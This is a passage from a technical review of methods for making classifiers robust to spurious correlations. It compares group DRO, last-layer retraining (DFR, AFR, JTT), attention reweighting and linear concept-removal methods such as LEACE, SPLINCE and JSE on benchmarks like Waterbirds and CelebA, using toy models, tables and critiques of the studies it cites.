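Weighting groups equally doesn't account for some groups being harder to learn than others. If the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, some choice of fixed group weights always makes the group DRO solution optimal, but this isn't guaranteed for neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two training examples and one parameter. One value of the parameter keeps both losses at 0.6 or below, but every weighted average of the losses is lowest at a value where one of them is 1.0.

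### Why discarding data can help

Discarding most of the training data can improve a model's performance on its worst group, even though more data usually improves a model. Chaudhuri and colleagues offer an explanation for linear classifiers that separate the training classes perfectly. With the usual logistic loss, long training moves such a classifier towards the maximum-margin boundary, which lies halfway between the closest points of the two classes. Outliers affect which points are closest, and a larger sample tends to contain more extreme outliers.

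For example, suppose a single number describes each bird. Landbirds are normally distributed around −4 and waterbirds around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the best boundary is 0. The highest value among 1,000 landbirds is typically about −0.8 and the lowest among 10 waterbirds about 2.5, so the boundary ends up near 0.85, halfway between them. The classifier then misclassifies about 25 times as many new waterbirds as it would with a boundary at 0. If we keep only 10 landbirds, their highest value is typically about −2.5, and the boundary moves back to around 0.

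When the classes are the same size but the groups within them differ in size, the boundary tilts instead of shifting. Dropping examples makes no difference if the data have a hard limit, as in a uniform distribution, because large and small samples both extend almost to that limit.

It is unclear how much this explains results on real benchmarks. Hill and colleagues trained new heads for ten times the usual number of steps, and the heads still had not reached the maximum-margin boundary.

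### Deep feature reweighting

A few hundred images are very little for training a whole network, but they can be enough for a head. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) works as follows:

1. Train a network in the standard way.
2. Freeze the backbone, meaning every layer before the head.
3. Take held-out data with group labels and drop examples until all groups are equally large.
4. Fit a new head to the representations of these examples by logistic regression.

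In balanced data, water backgrounds are as common among landbirds as among waterbirds. The background number in the toy model then does not help predict the right answer, so the new head learns to use only the core number.

Last-layer retraining can only work if the backbone has learned the core feature. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) agree with Kirichenko and colleagues that the backbone often learns it during standard training.

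Later experiments also suggest that much of the problem lies in the head. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained backbones on Waterbirds in four ways. Worst-group accuracy varied by 12.2 percentage points across the four with their original heads, but by only 1.25 points after they fitted a new head to each backbone using group-balanced data.

The new head should be fitted to data held out from the original training. Wang and colleagues fitted heads on the same backbones using either group-balanced training data or group-balanced validation data. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% with training data and 92.5% with validation data. This is probably because the network has memorized its 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so the new head can easily classify their representations while still relying on the background. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has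 1,387 images, the difference was only 1.8 points.

### Doing without group labels

DFR needs group labels for the held-out data. Several methods instead use the original model's mistakes, or only the class labels, to decide which examples should count more.

**Just Train Twice (JTT)**, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a standard model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. The first model must not fit the training data perfectly, or there would be no mistakes to find. Sagawa and colleagues' early-stopped standard model would work well for this on Waterbirds, because it misclassified about 93% of the worst group's training images. JTT's weakness is that it can also give more weight to examples that are difficult for other reasons, such as a wrong label.

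**Class-balanced retraining** fits a new head to held-out data with the same number of examples from each class, but not necessarily from each group. It doesn't correct the imbalance within each class, so if 95% of the waterbirds are on water before balancing, about 95% still are afterwards.

**Automatic feature reweighting (AFR)**, from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, also retrains only the head. Its held-out data have the same imbalance as the training data, but each example gets a weight proportional to

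β × exp(−γp)

Here p is the probability that the original model gives to the correct class, and β is 1 divided by the number of held-out examples in that class. The setting γ controls how strongly the method favours examples that the original model predicts poorly. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one from the same class with p = 0.9. With γ = 0, the formula only balances the classes.

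If the original model relies on the background, waterbirds on land tend to get low values of p and therefore high weights. In one example from Qiu and colleagues, with γ = 4.4, the total weights of the four groups were 23%, 15%, 31% and 31%. These are close to the 25% each group would have in a balanced dataset, even though the method used no group labels to fit the head.

JTT and AFR still use group labels on validation data to choose settings such as γ. Wang and colleagues collected the worst-group accuracies that researchers originally reported for these methods:

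| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and choosing settings | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |
| Balanced group sampling | Training and choosing settings | 87.6% | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| JTT | Choosing settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| AFR | Choosing settings | 90.4% | 82.0% | 68.7% |
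| DFR | Fitting the head and choosing settings | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |

These figures show how reported results changed over time, but they are less useful for ranking the methods because the experiments differed. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists only 78.6% for group DRO on Waterbirds, a figure taken from a later benchmark study. On CivilComments, according to Hill and colleagues, the JTT and AFR researchers scored the identities separately, while Kirichenko and colleagues merged them.

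### Why does retraining the head help?

In 2023, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar reported that retraining a model's last layer on held-out data could improve worst-group accuracy even when those data were as imbalanced as the training data. They called this a "free lunch". Hill and colleagues investigated why it happens.

They first suspected neural collapse, in which training pulls the representations of all examples in a class towards the class average. Common groups dominate that average, so the original head would fit them best. The representations of held-out examples would not have collapsed, and a head trained on them might approach the maximum-margin boundary and treat the groups more equally.

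The evidence did not support this idea. Hill and colleagues measured the spread within classes relative to the distance between classes, which would be zero under complete collapse. The exact calculation would have needed about 150 gigabytes of memory for Waterbirds, so they developed an estimate that needs about 2 megabytes. The measure did not approach zero on any of the four benchmarks (Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI), even after more than three times the usual amount of training. It was also similar on training and held-out data.

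Hill and colleagues also found little support for the maximum-margin part of the explanation. Heads approach the maximum-margin boundary very slowly, and groups' margins correlated only weakly with their test accuracy on Waterbirds (under 0.3). On CivilComments, the correlations were close to zero or slightly negative.

They then tested whether the balance of the held-out data was responsible. The group ratio is the size of the rare group in a class divided by the size of the common one, so a ratio of 0.05 means one rare example for every 20 common ones. They varied this ratio from 0.05 to 1.0 in both the training data and the held-out data, while keeping the classes equal in size and the amount of data constant. To make the comparison fair, they gave the standard models the held-out data as extra training data.

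Retraining the last layer helped substantially only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it hurt when they were less balanced. The worst-group accuracies of retrained and standard models were also correlated across group ratios, with an average correlation of 0.93 on Waterbirds, above 0.99 on CivilComments, 0.74 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. These averages cover only five ratios. Equal groups are not always best, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size.

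The result also held when the datasets kept their usual proportions. Without balancing, a retrained head scored either worse than standard training or within one standard deviation of it on all four benchmarks. On MultiNLI, which already has classes of equal size, standard training beat every version of head retraining.

This gives a less surprising explanation of the free lunch. On CelebA and CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues trained their original models by repeating examples to equalize the classes, which works badly on those datasets and left a lot of room for improvement. On Waterbirds, they fitted the new head to half of the validation set, whose groups are better balanced than the training set's. The same explanation fits AFR, because its weights make the groups more equal.

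Retraining the head still has an advantage. On CelebA, reweighting the classes while training the whole network gave very poor worst-group accuracy. Class-balanced retraining of that network's head raised that accuracy to the level of the best class-balanced standard model. Hill and colleagues attribute the improvement to fitting only a linear head on a fixed representation, which avoids the instability of training the whole network. Balancing a small held-out set and retraining the head on it can therefore give much of the benefit. A few combinations beat every standard model by at least one standard deviation, so balance may not explain all of the gains from retraining the head, though each result comes from only three runs.

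### When a new head is not enough

A new head can only use what the backbone provides. If the backbone never learned to recognize the bird, no choice of weights in the head will help. A backbone can also learn both bird and background but combine them in a way that a linear head can't separate.

In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trace this second problem to global average pooling, a common step in convolutional image networks such as ResNet-50. The last convolutional layer produces many grids of activations, with each position corresponding to part of the image. One grid may respond to both the bird in the middle and the water around it. Pooling replaces each grid with its average, which mixes the two responses.

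When averages mix bird and water, the head can still isolate the bird, but only if some weighted sum of the averages separates the two. For example, if one average equals bird + water and another equals bird + 2 × water, the head can double the first and subtract the second, which leaves only the bird.

To test this, Chew and Wang used images that combine a photograph, which determines the label, with a handwritten digit, the spurious feature. They replaced either the photograph or the digit with one from another image and measured how much the model's output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total effect after standard training and 81.6% after DFR. It accounted for 95.6% in a model trained on data where the digit was useless for predicting the label, so DFR removed less than half of the excess reliance on the digit.

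Their method, **Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR)**, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A small attention module computes the weights for each image from the grids, so it can give more weight to positions that show the bird. DAR trains this module together with a new head on balanced data and keeps the rest of the network frozen. In the digit experiment, DAR raised the photograph's share to 95.2%.

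On six image datasets, DAR beat DFR by 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points in accuracy on the examples where the spurious correlation fails. On Waterbirds, DAR reached 74.6% against DFR's 73.3%, but group DRO reached 76.7%. These accuracies are low partly because the networks were smaller than usual and started from random weights. Retraining the last convolutional layer along with the head gave a smaller improvement than DAR, although it involved more weights, so extra capacity alone does not explain DAR's advantage. DAR had no advantage on coloured digits, where the spurious feature (colour) and the core feature (shape) occupy the same place.

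Even if a repaired model does well, its backbone may still make the shortcut easy to relearn. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, tested this on CelebA by freezing trained backbones and fitting new heads to the original, biased data. With a new head, a group DRO model's score on its worst group fell from 86.3% to 40.7%, while a standard backbone scored 40.0%. The group DRO backbone therefore offered almost no more protection against a biased new head than the standard one, even though group DRO retrains the whole network.

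A linear classifier could also predict gender from the group DRO representation with 92.5% accuracy. As Deng and colleagues note, this shows only that the information was available, not that the original head used it.

They propose adding a penalty while training the backbone:

total loss = usual loss + λ × average over classes of ‖difference in means‖²/d

The difference is between the mean representations of men and women with the same hair colour, and d is the number of activations. Steering methods use this same within-class difference in means as a direction and remove it with an edit, while here training shrinks it. The penalty requires labels for the spurious feature throughout the training data.

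| CelebA model | Original head | New head fitted to biased data | Accuracy of reading gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 92.5% |
| Group DRO with penalty | 88.0% | 64.1% | 72.2% |

The first two columns of figures show worst-group accuracy. The penalty made the backbone much more resistant to a biased new head but did not remove all gender information. Matching the means exactly would stop linear classifiers from detecting gender within each hair colour, but training only brings the means closer. A classifier given examples of both hair colours can also use the correlation between hair colour and gender.

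The protection mostly disappeared when Deng and colleagues resumed standard training of the whole network on the biased data. After 30 more passes, worst-group accuracy was 42.6% for group DRO alone and 44.4% with the penalty. The penalty helped DFR more, raising worst-group accuracy from 43.7% to 63.5%, but the results varied widely between the three runs.

The penalty also removed information that another task might need. Accuracy at detecting lipstick from the group DRO representation fell from 88.4% to 67.8%, probably because lipstick correlates strongly with gender in CelebA.

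Park and colleagues also train the backbone and head together, using the group means to guide both. They compute a spurious direction from differences between backgrounds within a class, and a core direction from differences between classes on the same background. Their loss penalizes a head that aligns with the spurious direction and rewards one that aligns with the core direction. They report a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds, which is 12.6 points above the group DRO figure in their comparison but slightly below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues originally reported for group DRO.

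## When is removing a feature enough, and when does it destroy what the model needs?

As with P-ClArC, any linear removal just before the head amounts to choosing a new head. Let P be the matrix that deletes a direction from the representation x, and let w be the head's weights. Then

w·(Px) = (Pw)·x

because an orthogonal projection equals its own transpose. The new head is Pw. For edits such as LEACE, which are not orthogonal, the transpose of P takes its place, and any constant shift goes into the head's constant term.

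Last-layer retraining can therefore in principle find any head that linear removal at this layer produces, and may find a better one. But removal requires estimating much less. A ResNet-50 passes 2,048 numbers to its head, and a small set of labelled images may be enough to estimate one direction but not to fit 2,048 weights.

The rule still holds if someone refits the head after the removal. New weights u give the scores (Pu)·x, and Pu has no component along the deleted direction. Removing the direction and refitting the head is therefore last-layer retraining with a constraint, which helps if the deleted direction encodes the background but hurts if it encodes part of the bird.

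Editing an earlier layer can achieve more. Suppose a network computes the toy model's two numbers but passes the head only their weighted sum, core + 2 × spurious. Landbirds on land are then at −3, waterbirds on land at −1, landbirds on water at 1 and waterbirds on water at 3. The classes alternate, so no linear head can separate them, even if retrained. Deleting the spurious number before the addition leaves 1 for every waterbird and −1 for every landbird. Retraining the earlier layers could make the same correction.

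A new linear head also cannot replicate nonlinear edits, such as muting units in a sparse autoencoder or checking each image before deciding whether to edit it.

### How removal goes wrong in the toy model

Deleting the true background direction, (0, 1), corrects all four groups, but in practice someone has to estimate that direction.

Suppose the two classes are equally large and 87.5% of the birds are on their usual background. The core number then averages 0.75 on water and −0.75 on land. The difference in means between water and land backgrounds, pooled over both classes, is (1.5, 2), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. Deleting this direction turns the head into (−0.32, 0.24), so waterbird features now count as evidence for a landbird. The table shows the resulting scores, which should be positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds.

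| | Delete (0, 1) | Delete (0.6, 0.8) | Delete (0.6, 0.8) and refit head | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent head | (1, 0) | (−0.32, 0.24) | (0.8, −0.6) | (1, −0.75) |
| Waterbird on water | 1 | −0.08 (wrong) | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | −0.56 (wrong) | 1.4 | 1.75 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | 0.56 (wrong) | −1.4 | −1.75 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | 0.08 (wrong) | −0.2 | −0.25 |

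The frozen head misclassifies all four groups after the faulty deletion, but refitting the head corrects this for every group, so the deletion didn't destroy all the information about the bird. LEACE, fitted to the same data, turns each representation into (core − 0.75 × spurious, 0), which the frozen head classifies correctly for all four groups.

However, with LEACE, the background now shifts the score away from the class it usually appears with, so the common groups are close to the boundary and the rare groups are far from it. If the core number had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the LEACE head would be right about 69% of the time on the common groups and almost always on the rare ones. The head (1, 0) would be right about 98% of the time on all four groups.

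The problem gets worse as the correlation gets stronger. After LEACE, the common groups have scores of size 2(1 − m), where m is the share of birds on their usual background. The size falls from 1 when m is 50% to 0.1 when m is 95%.

This damage comes from the correlation between bird and background in the data, since the toy network stores the two in separate numbers. When 87.5% of birds match their background, the bird alone predicts the background with 87.5% accuracy. An edit that hides the background from every linear classifier must therefore also remove some information about the bird. After LEACE, a least-squares fit can recover only 44% of the variation in the core number, which encodes the bird, down from 100%.

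Fitting LEACE to data with four groups of equal size would avoid this, because the correlation would be zero and the edit would return (core, 0). But anyone with such data could also fit a new head on it, as DFR does.

### When the choice of edit stops mattering

Deleting (0.6, 0.8) and applying LEACE both send the same direction to zero and differ only in how they rearrange what is left. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that refitting the head without regularization leads to exactly the same predictions after any two projections that send the same directions to zero, as long as the loss has a unique minimum. This is because an invertible linear map converts what is left after one projection into what is left after the other, and the new head's weights can absorb that map.

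LEACE's advantage of changing the representation as little as possible therefore matters only when the head stays frozen or when its refitting includes regularization. For these cases, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters propose the method that later papers call SPLINCE. It imposes two conditions on the edit P:

PΣₓz = 0 and PΣₓy = Σₓy

Here Σₓz is the covariance of the representation with the unwanted property, and Σₓy is its covariance with the class label. Among the edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the representations least.

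In the toy model, SPLINCE keeps the average waterbird at (1, 0.75), as the second condition requires, but this can move individual birds a long way. The waterbird on land goes from (1, −1) to (4, 3), and the waterbird on water from (1, 1) to about (0.57, 0.43). The frozen head gives the same four answers as with LEACE, but with larger scores.

In experiments with BERT and a multilingual text model, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters refitted the head with regularization after each edit. SPLINCE had higher worst-group accuracy than LEACE when the correlation between task and property was strong. The researchers also tested frozen language models on prompts such as "the plumber wanted that", which a model might continue with "he" or "she". They wanted to remove stereotypes about professions but keep factual gender, as in "waitress".

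In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6 before any edit, and by about 0.8 after either LEACE or SPLINCE. The multiplier for factual gender was 15.7 before the edit, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE, so SPLINCE strengthened the factual signal instead of just preserving it. In Llama 3 8B, the factual multiplier fell from 19.0 to 13.4 with SPLINCE and to 7.7 with LEACE.

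The method sometimes fails in middle layers, and there is no theory yet of when it should beat LEACE.

### Why classifiers for the background pick up the bird

Removal methods such as INLP depend on a probe, a classifier that detects the unwanted property. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), Kumar, Tan and Sharma made conditions as favourable as possible for a probe to learn to use only the property's own features, but the trained probe still gave some weight to other features.

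A small change to the toy model shows one way this can happen. If the background number has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the bird number provides extra evidence about the background. The best least-squares probe then gives the background number a weight of 0.64 and the bird number a weight of 0.27, so deleting the probe's direction also removes some of the information about the bird.

This also makes removal unreliable as a test of what a model uses. If accuracy falls after someone removes the background, the model may have relied on the background, or the edit may have damaged its representation of the bird. Holstege and colleagues checked this with a BERT model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. The spurious feature was two exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence. They trained the model only on examples without the marks, so training gave it no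 reason to rely on them, and removing them from its representations should not have affected accuracy. But every method they tried except their own reduced accuracy, and the loss was larger when the marks correlated more strongly with the label in the data used to fit the edit.

### Separating bird and background first

Their own method, joint subspace estimation (JSE), treats a direction as background only if it passes two tests. It must predict the background better than always guessing the most common background, and better than it predicts the bird. Both tests weight the four groups equally. Otherwise, a direction for the bird could look like a good background direction, because bird and background match in most images.

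Holstege and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds in which between 50% and 95% of the birds matched their background. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each version, compressed its final representation to 300 numbers, removed the background and refitted the head. The test images had no correlation. These are the accuracies when 90% of the training birds matched, averaged over five runs:

| Group | Standard training | INLP | RLACE | LEACE | JSE |
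|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.4% | 71.8% | 57.4% | 61.1% | 91.9% |
| Landbird on water | 77.5% | 89.8% | 92.9% | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.7% | 96.1% | 95.4% | 89.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 92.0% | 79.7% | 75.5% | 78.6% | 88.8% |
| Worst group | 72.4% | 71.8% | 57.4% | 61.1% | 87.8% |

(The worst group can differ between runs, so its average can be lower than every group's average.)

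As the toy model predicts, the common groups do worst and the rare ones do best after INLP, RLACE or LEACE, so these methods have reversed the shortcut instead of removing it. LEACE did no harm when there was no correlation, with a worst-group accuracy of 87.6%, but that accuracy fell to 81.0% when 70% of the birds matched their backgrounds and to 61.1% when 90% did.

JSE did much better, but it didn't clearly beat retraining the head. When Holstege and colleagues instead refitted the head to the same representations with all groups weighted equally, worst-group accuracy was 87.6% on this version of Waterbirds. When 95% of the birds matched their backgrounds, retraining the head reached 86.4% and JSE reached 83.3%. They suggest that in that case JSE has too few exceptions to tell the two features apart.

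On a version of CelebA with the same 90% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 55.3% with standard training, 59.6% with LEACE, 74.4% with JSE and 77.9% with the reweighted head.

JSE has a slight advantage when labels for the spurious feature are scarce. It can estimate the feature from a small labelled set, remove it from every image and then fit the head using all the class labels. On Waterbirds, with 500 or 1,000 background labels, its worst-group accuracy was on average slightly higher than the reweighted head's. On CelebA, it was higher with 500 labels but not with 1,000 or 1,500, and the results varied a lot between runs.

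JSE had a clearer advantage on synthetic data, where Holstege and colleagues knew the true features. At a correlation of 0.9, worst-group accuracy was 80.3% with JSE and 73.9% with the reweighted head. The features were continuous, but the group labels were binary. Balancing the groups therefore left some correlation between the features within each group, so using the spurious feature could still help the reweighted head. A constraint can thus produce a better head than group-balanced retraining, even though retraining could in principle reach the same weights.

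Holstege and colleagues tested JSE's assumption that the features are perpendicular by putting them at an angle of 75° in the synthetic data. JSE became slightly worse but still beat the other removal methods. JSE did less well on the exclamation-mark task when they fine-tuned BERT on data with the correlation. With the correlation at 90%, worst-group accuracy was 49.7% with standard training, 63.4% with JSE and 67.6% with LEACE. They suspect that fine-tuning made the two features overlap in BERT's representation.

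### When the network itself mixes the features

Correlated data can bias an estimate even if the network represents bird and background separately. Entanglement is a different problem, in which the network uses the same activations to represent both.

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) studied networks that had never trained on Waterbirds. They measured how strongly each activation depended on the bird's pixels and on the background's, then fitted a classification head to only the activations that depended most on the bird. With a ResNet-50, keeping 100 activations raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. The same approach gave no improvement with DINOv2, a vision transformer, probably because few of its activations responded only to the bird or only to the background.

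They then trained a linear autoencoder to split the ResNet-50 representation into three parts: one that predicts the bird, one that predicts the background, and one that holds the remaining information needed to reconstruct the original. They trained it on equal numbers of examples from all four groups and penalized statistical dependence between the bird and background parts. A head fitted only to the bird part reached 78.7%, or 81.7% after they reduced that part to its 20 main directions of variation.

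These steps are all linear, so the final classifier is still a linear head on the original representation. To estimate the best such a head could do, Darbinyan and colleagues fitted heads to test images, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, and got 82.9%. The representation therefore already contained most of the necessary information, but an ordinary fit to the biased training data didn't recover it.

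Removing a feature during training doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Deep Concept Removal* (Klochkov, Ton and colleagues, 2023) fits a linear classifier for the unwanted concept at several layers and penalizes the squared length of its weight vector. A long weight vector suggests that the layer holds information about the concept, so the penalty encourages the network to remove it. The method retrains the network but has the same goal as concept removal.

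It worked on CelebA and failed on Waterbirds. Klochkov and colleagues compared their worst-group accuracies with figures from earlier studies:

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% |
| Deep Concept Removal | 83.9% | 68.2% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% |

Comparisons between studies are rough, but a loss of 17 points on Waterbirds is too large to ignore. Correlated examples probably don't explain it. The CelebA examples of gender all showed people with brown hair, and the Waterbirds examples came from the validation images, where bird type and background are much less correlated than in training.

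Klochkov and colleagues suggest that low-level features are more deeply embedded in a network than high-level ones such as gender, and so harder to remove. They found a similar contrast with handwritten digits. Their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 96.5% when the spurious feature was a pattern of stripes, but 57.4% when it was colour, and the colour results varied widely between runs. However, the colour task was harder because a quarter of its labels were deliberately wrong, so no method could be expected to exceed about 75%. Standard training reached only 0.2% on the colour task, so the method did help.

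Another experiment by Klochkov and colleagues supports acting before the last layer. They trained three simple networks on striped digits and tested them on plain ones, applying the penalty only to the final representation. Two networks reached up to 98% accuracy, but the third reached only 84%. Its middle layers were much wider than its final representation, and the researchers speculate that compressing the information into fewer numbers had mixed the stripes with the digits. Adding the penalty at the widest middle layer raised this network's accuracy to about 98%.

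### Disentangling before erasing

If removing one feature damages another, it may help to reduce the overlap before removing anything. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure the overlap as interference:

interference = 1 − (score for the bird after erasing the background) / (score for the bird before)

The score is how much better a probe predicts the bird than a constant guess does. In the toy model, LEACE reduces the least-squares score to 44% of its original value, so the interference is 0.56.

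Their method trains a transformation of the representation that lowers the interference but preserves the scores of chosen concepts. An existing method such as LEACE then performs the erasure. For one version of the interference measure, they prove that an invertible linear transformation leaves the interference unchanged, so the trained transformation must discard information or be nonlinear to lower it.

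They tested the method on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50 that had trained only on ordinary photographs. These are the worst-group accuracies for edits that left little linear information about the background:

| Method | Erase directly | Disentangle first |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 27.9% | 66.0% |
| LEACE | 13.7% | 74.5% |
| SPLINCE | 13.7% | 74.2% |

Erasing the background directly left accuracy far below the 56.5% the model reached without any edit. Disentangling before erasing raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.9 points across four datasets and seven erasure methods. Much of the difference on Waterbirds depends on how thoroughly the background has to be removed, because several of the ordinary methods recovered a lot of accuracy when Pont and Garth let them leave more of it in.

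When used alone, LEACE and SPLINCE had identical scores on three of the four datasets, as expected from the theorem about refitted heads if regularization had little effect. Preserving the covariance with the class label did not prevent the damage on Waterbirds, but changing the representation before removal did. That change required training with labels for both concepts, which loses some of the simplicity that makes removal attractive.

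### Removing the feature only where it does harm

Reactive ClArC removes the feature only from images that a check selects, so an imperfect direction can't damage the rest. In the ISIC training data, where only benign lesions have patches, using a perfect patch detector as the check would leave every malignant image unchanged.

This limits how many images the edit can harm, but not how much it harms each one. If an artifact appears in 5% of images and the edit causes errors on a fifth of those, average accuracy falls by only one percentage point. But accuracy would fall by 20 points in a group where every image has the artifact, so the method could look safe on average accuracy and still fail on worst-group accuracy.

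Applying the edit only where a detector finds the spurious feature also works better for bandages than for backgrounds. Suppose a detector in the toy model applied the LEACE edit only to images with water. The model would classify both groups on water correctly, but the waterbird on land would keep its original score of −1 and stay misclassified. Land is as misleading as water in this model, so every image needs the correction.

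Selective removal also gives up the guarantee that no linear classifier can detect the feature, a criticism Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters make of both Reactive ClArC and JSE. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the repair. Someone who has to show that gender can't be detected in a hiring model's representations needs the guarantee and may have to accept some loss of accuracy. For recognizing waterbirds on land, a head that doesn't use the background is enough, even if another classifier could still detect the background.

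## Which approach does better on the worst groups in image classifiers?

Retraining has reached the highest worst-group accuracies when there are many labelled examples from the rare groups. When there are only a few dozen, removing the spurious feature often does better, though not on every network. Three studies compare both approaches on image classifiers, but their designs don't all favour the same one.

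### Steering compared with group DRO

Gupta and colleagues tested directional ablation on vision transformers. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and UTKFace, a set of about 20,000 face photographs. In UTKFace the task is to recognize gender, and the spurious feature is age. They then deleted difference-in-means directions, using either one direction throughout the network or a separate one at every layer and position. These are the worst-group accuracies, with the better result wherever they tried directions from both classes:

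| Dataset | Standard training | One direction | Separate directions | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.5% | 76.5% | 84.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 64.8% | 62.2% | 88.9% |
| UTKFace | 74.3% | 79.7% | 51.0% | 81.6% |

Steering involves no training, but with the better version of ablation for each dataset, it still closed about three quarters of the gap between standard training and group DRO on Waterbirds and UTKFace, and two fifths of it on CelebA.

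Choosing the wrong version can hurt accuracy, however. On UTKFace, deleting separate directions left the worst group at about 50%, no better than guessing. Average accuracy also fell, from 84.5% to 74.4% with directions from men and 79.2% with directions from women, so the edit harmed more than the rare groups. This may be because some signs of age, such as facial hair, are also signs of gender, so each extra deletion risks removing part of the core feature.

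The comparison with group DRO is inexact because Gupta and colleagues took the group DRO figures from earlier work. They tested transformers, but Sagawa and colleagues got the Waterbirds and CelebA figures with ResNet-50 networks, so part of the gap may come from the network rather than the repair method. The results also leave out DFR, which would have been a closer comparison because it could have fitted a new head to the same transformers.

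The CelebA baseline is doubtful too. Its 47.8% matches a figure that Sagawa and colleagues reported for standard training of a ResNet-50. If Gupta and colleagues copied it, the 17-point gain on CelebA comes from comparing two different networks.

Other entries in the same table are wrong. The baseline for the text dataset MultiNLI repeats both CelebA figures. One MultiNLI result has a worst-group accuracy of 77.7% and an average of 73.0%, but the worst group can't score above the average. The "average group accuracy" for standard training on CelebA is 94.9%, but if one of four groups is at 47.8%, their mean can't exceed 87%. The 94.9% is probably ordinary average accuracy, mislabeled. The Waterbirds figures have none of these problems, so they are the best evidence in the study, although 84.0% is the highest result among four variants.

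### When few images have group labels

Ahsan and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and simpler network, on Waterbirds and ISIC. They then ran three repairs on these networks, giving each repair the same number of labelled images per group (25, 50, 100 or 200). The repairs were DFR, subsampling (training on a subset with groups of equal size), and muting 1% of the units in a sparse autoencoder.

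In this version of ISIC, half of the benign images and 0.5% of the malignant ones show a bandage. The worst group is malignant lesions with a bandage, so worst-group accuracy is the share of those lesions that the model classifies as malignant.

| Dataset and network | Labels per group | Standard training | Muting | DFR | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 25 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 27.7% |
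| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 200 | 33.5% | 74.8% | 73.0% | 58.1% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 25 | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 200 | 38.6% | 58.9% | 66.1% | 66.5% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 25 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 200 | 67.9% | 83.6% | 83.4% | 76.2% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 25 | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 53.1% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 200 | 20.2% | 50.3% | 57.0% | 72.1% |

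On ISIC with a ResNet-50, muting worked as well with 25 labels per group as with 200, since it uses the labels only to identify which units track the bandage. DFR has to use them to fit 2,048 weights. With 25 labels per group, it made the model worse than no repair, and it matched muting only with 200.

The number of weights can't be the whole explanation, because DFR did well on Waterbirds with the same type of network and equally few labels. The ResNet-50 was first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs that includes many birds. It probably represented birds clearly enough for DFR to learn to pick them out from a small sample, while the signs of a malignant lesion are subtler.

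Muting did much worse on AlexNet. On Waterbirds it did worse than both retraining methods at every number of labels, and with 200 labels the model still misclassified half of the worst group. Ahsan and colleagues observe that their method gives steady results where particular units clearly encode the shortcut, as with the ResNet-50 on ISIC. AlexNet's autoencoder may not have separated the background from the bird as cleanly.

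The test sets had only 100 images per group, so sampling alone gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The near-ties between muting and DFR at 200 labels therefore do not show which is better. The study's error ranges are mostly below 2 points, but they measure only the variation between three training runs.

DFR also did worse here than in its original tests. On Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, Kirichenko and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% for DFR, while Ahsan and colleagues got 83.4% with 200 labels per group. Most of that 9.5-point gap existed before the repair, since the unrepaired models scored 74.9% in the original study and 67.9% in the later one. DFR added 18.0 and 15.5 points, respectively.

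More labels would probably not have closed the rest of the gap, because going from 100 to 200 per group added only 0.1 points. Differences in how the researchers fitted the head are a more likely cause. Kirichenko and colleagues averaged ten heads, each fitted to a different balanced subset, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They found that both steps matter.

Unlike DFR, muting doesn't need examples from every group, an advantage that better tuning of DFR wouldn't remove. Using only benign images, 25 with a bandage and 25 without, muting still reached 74.3% on ISIC with the ResNet-50.

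### Two methods that combine explanation with retraining

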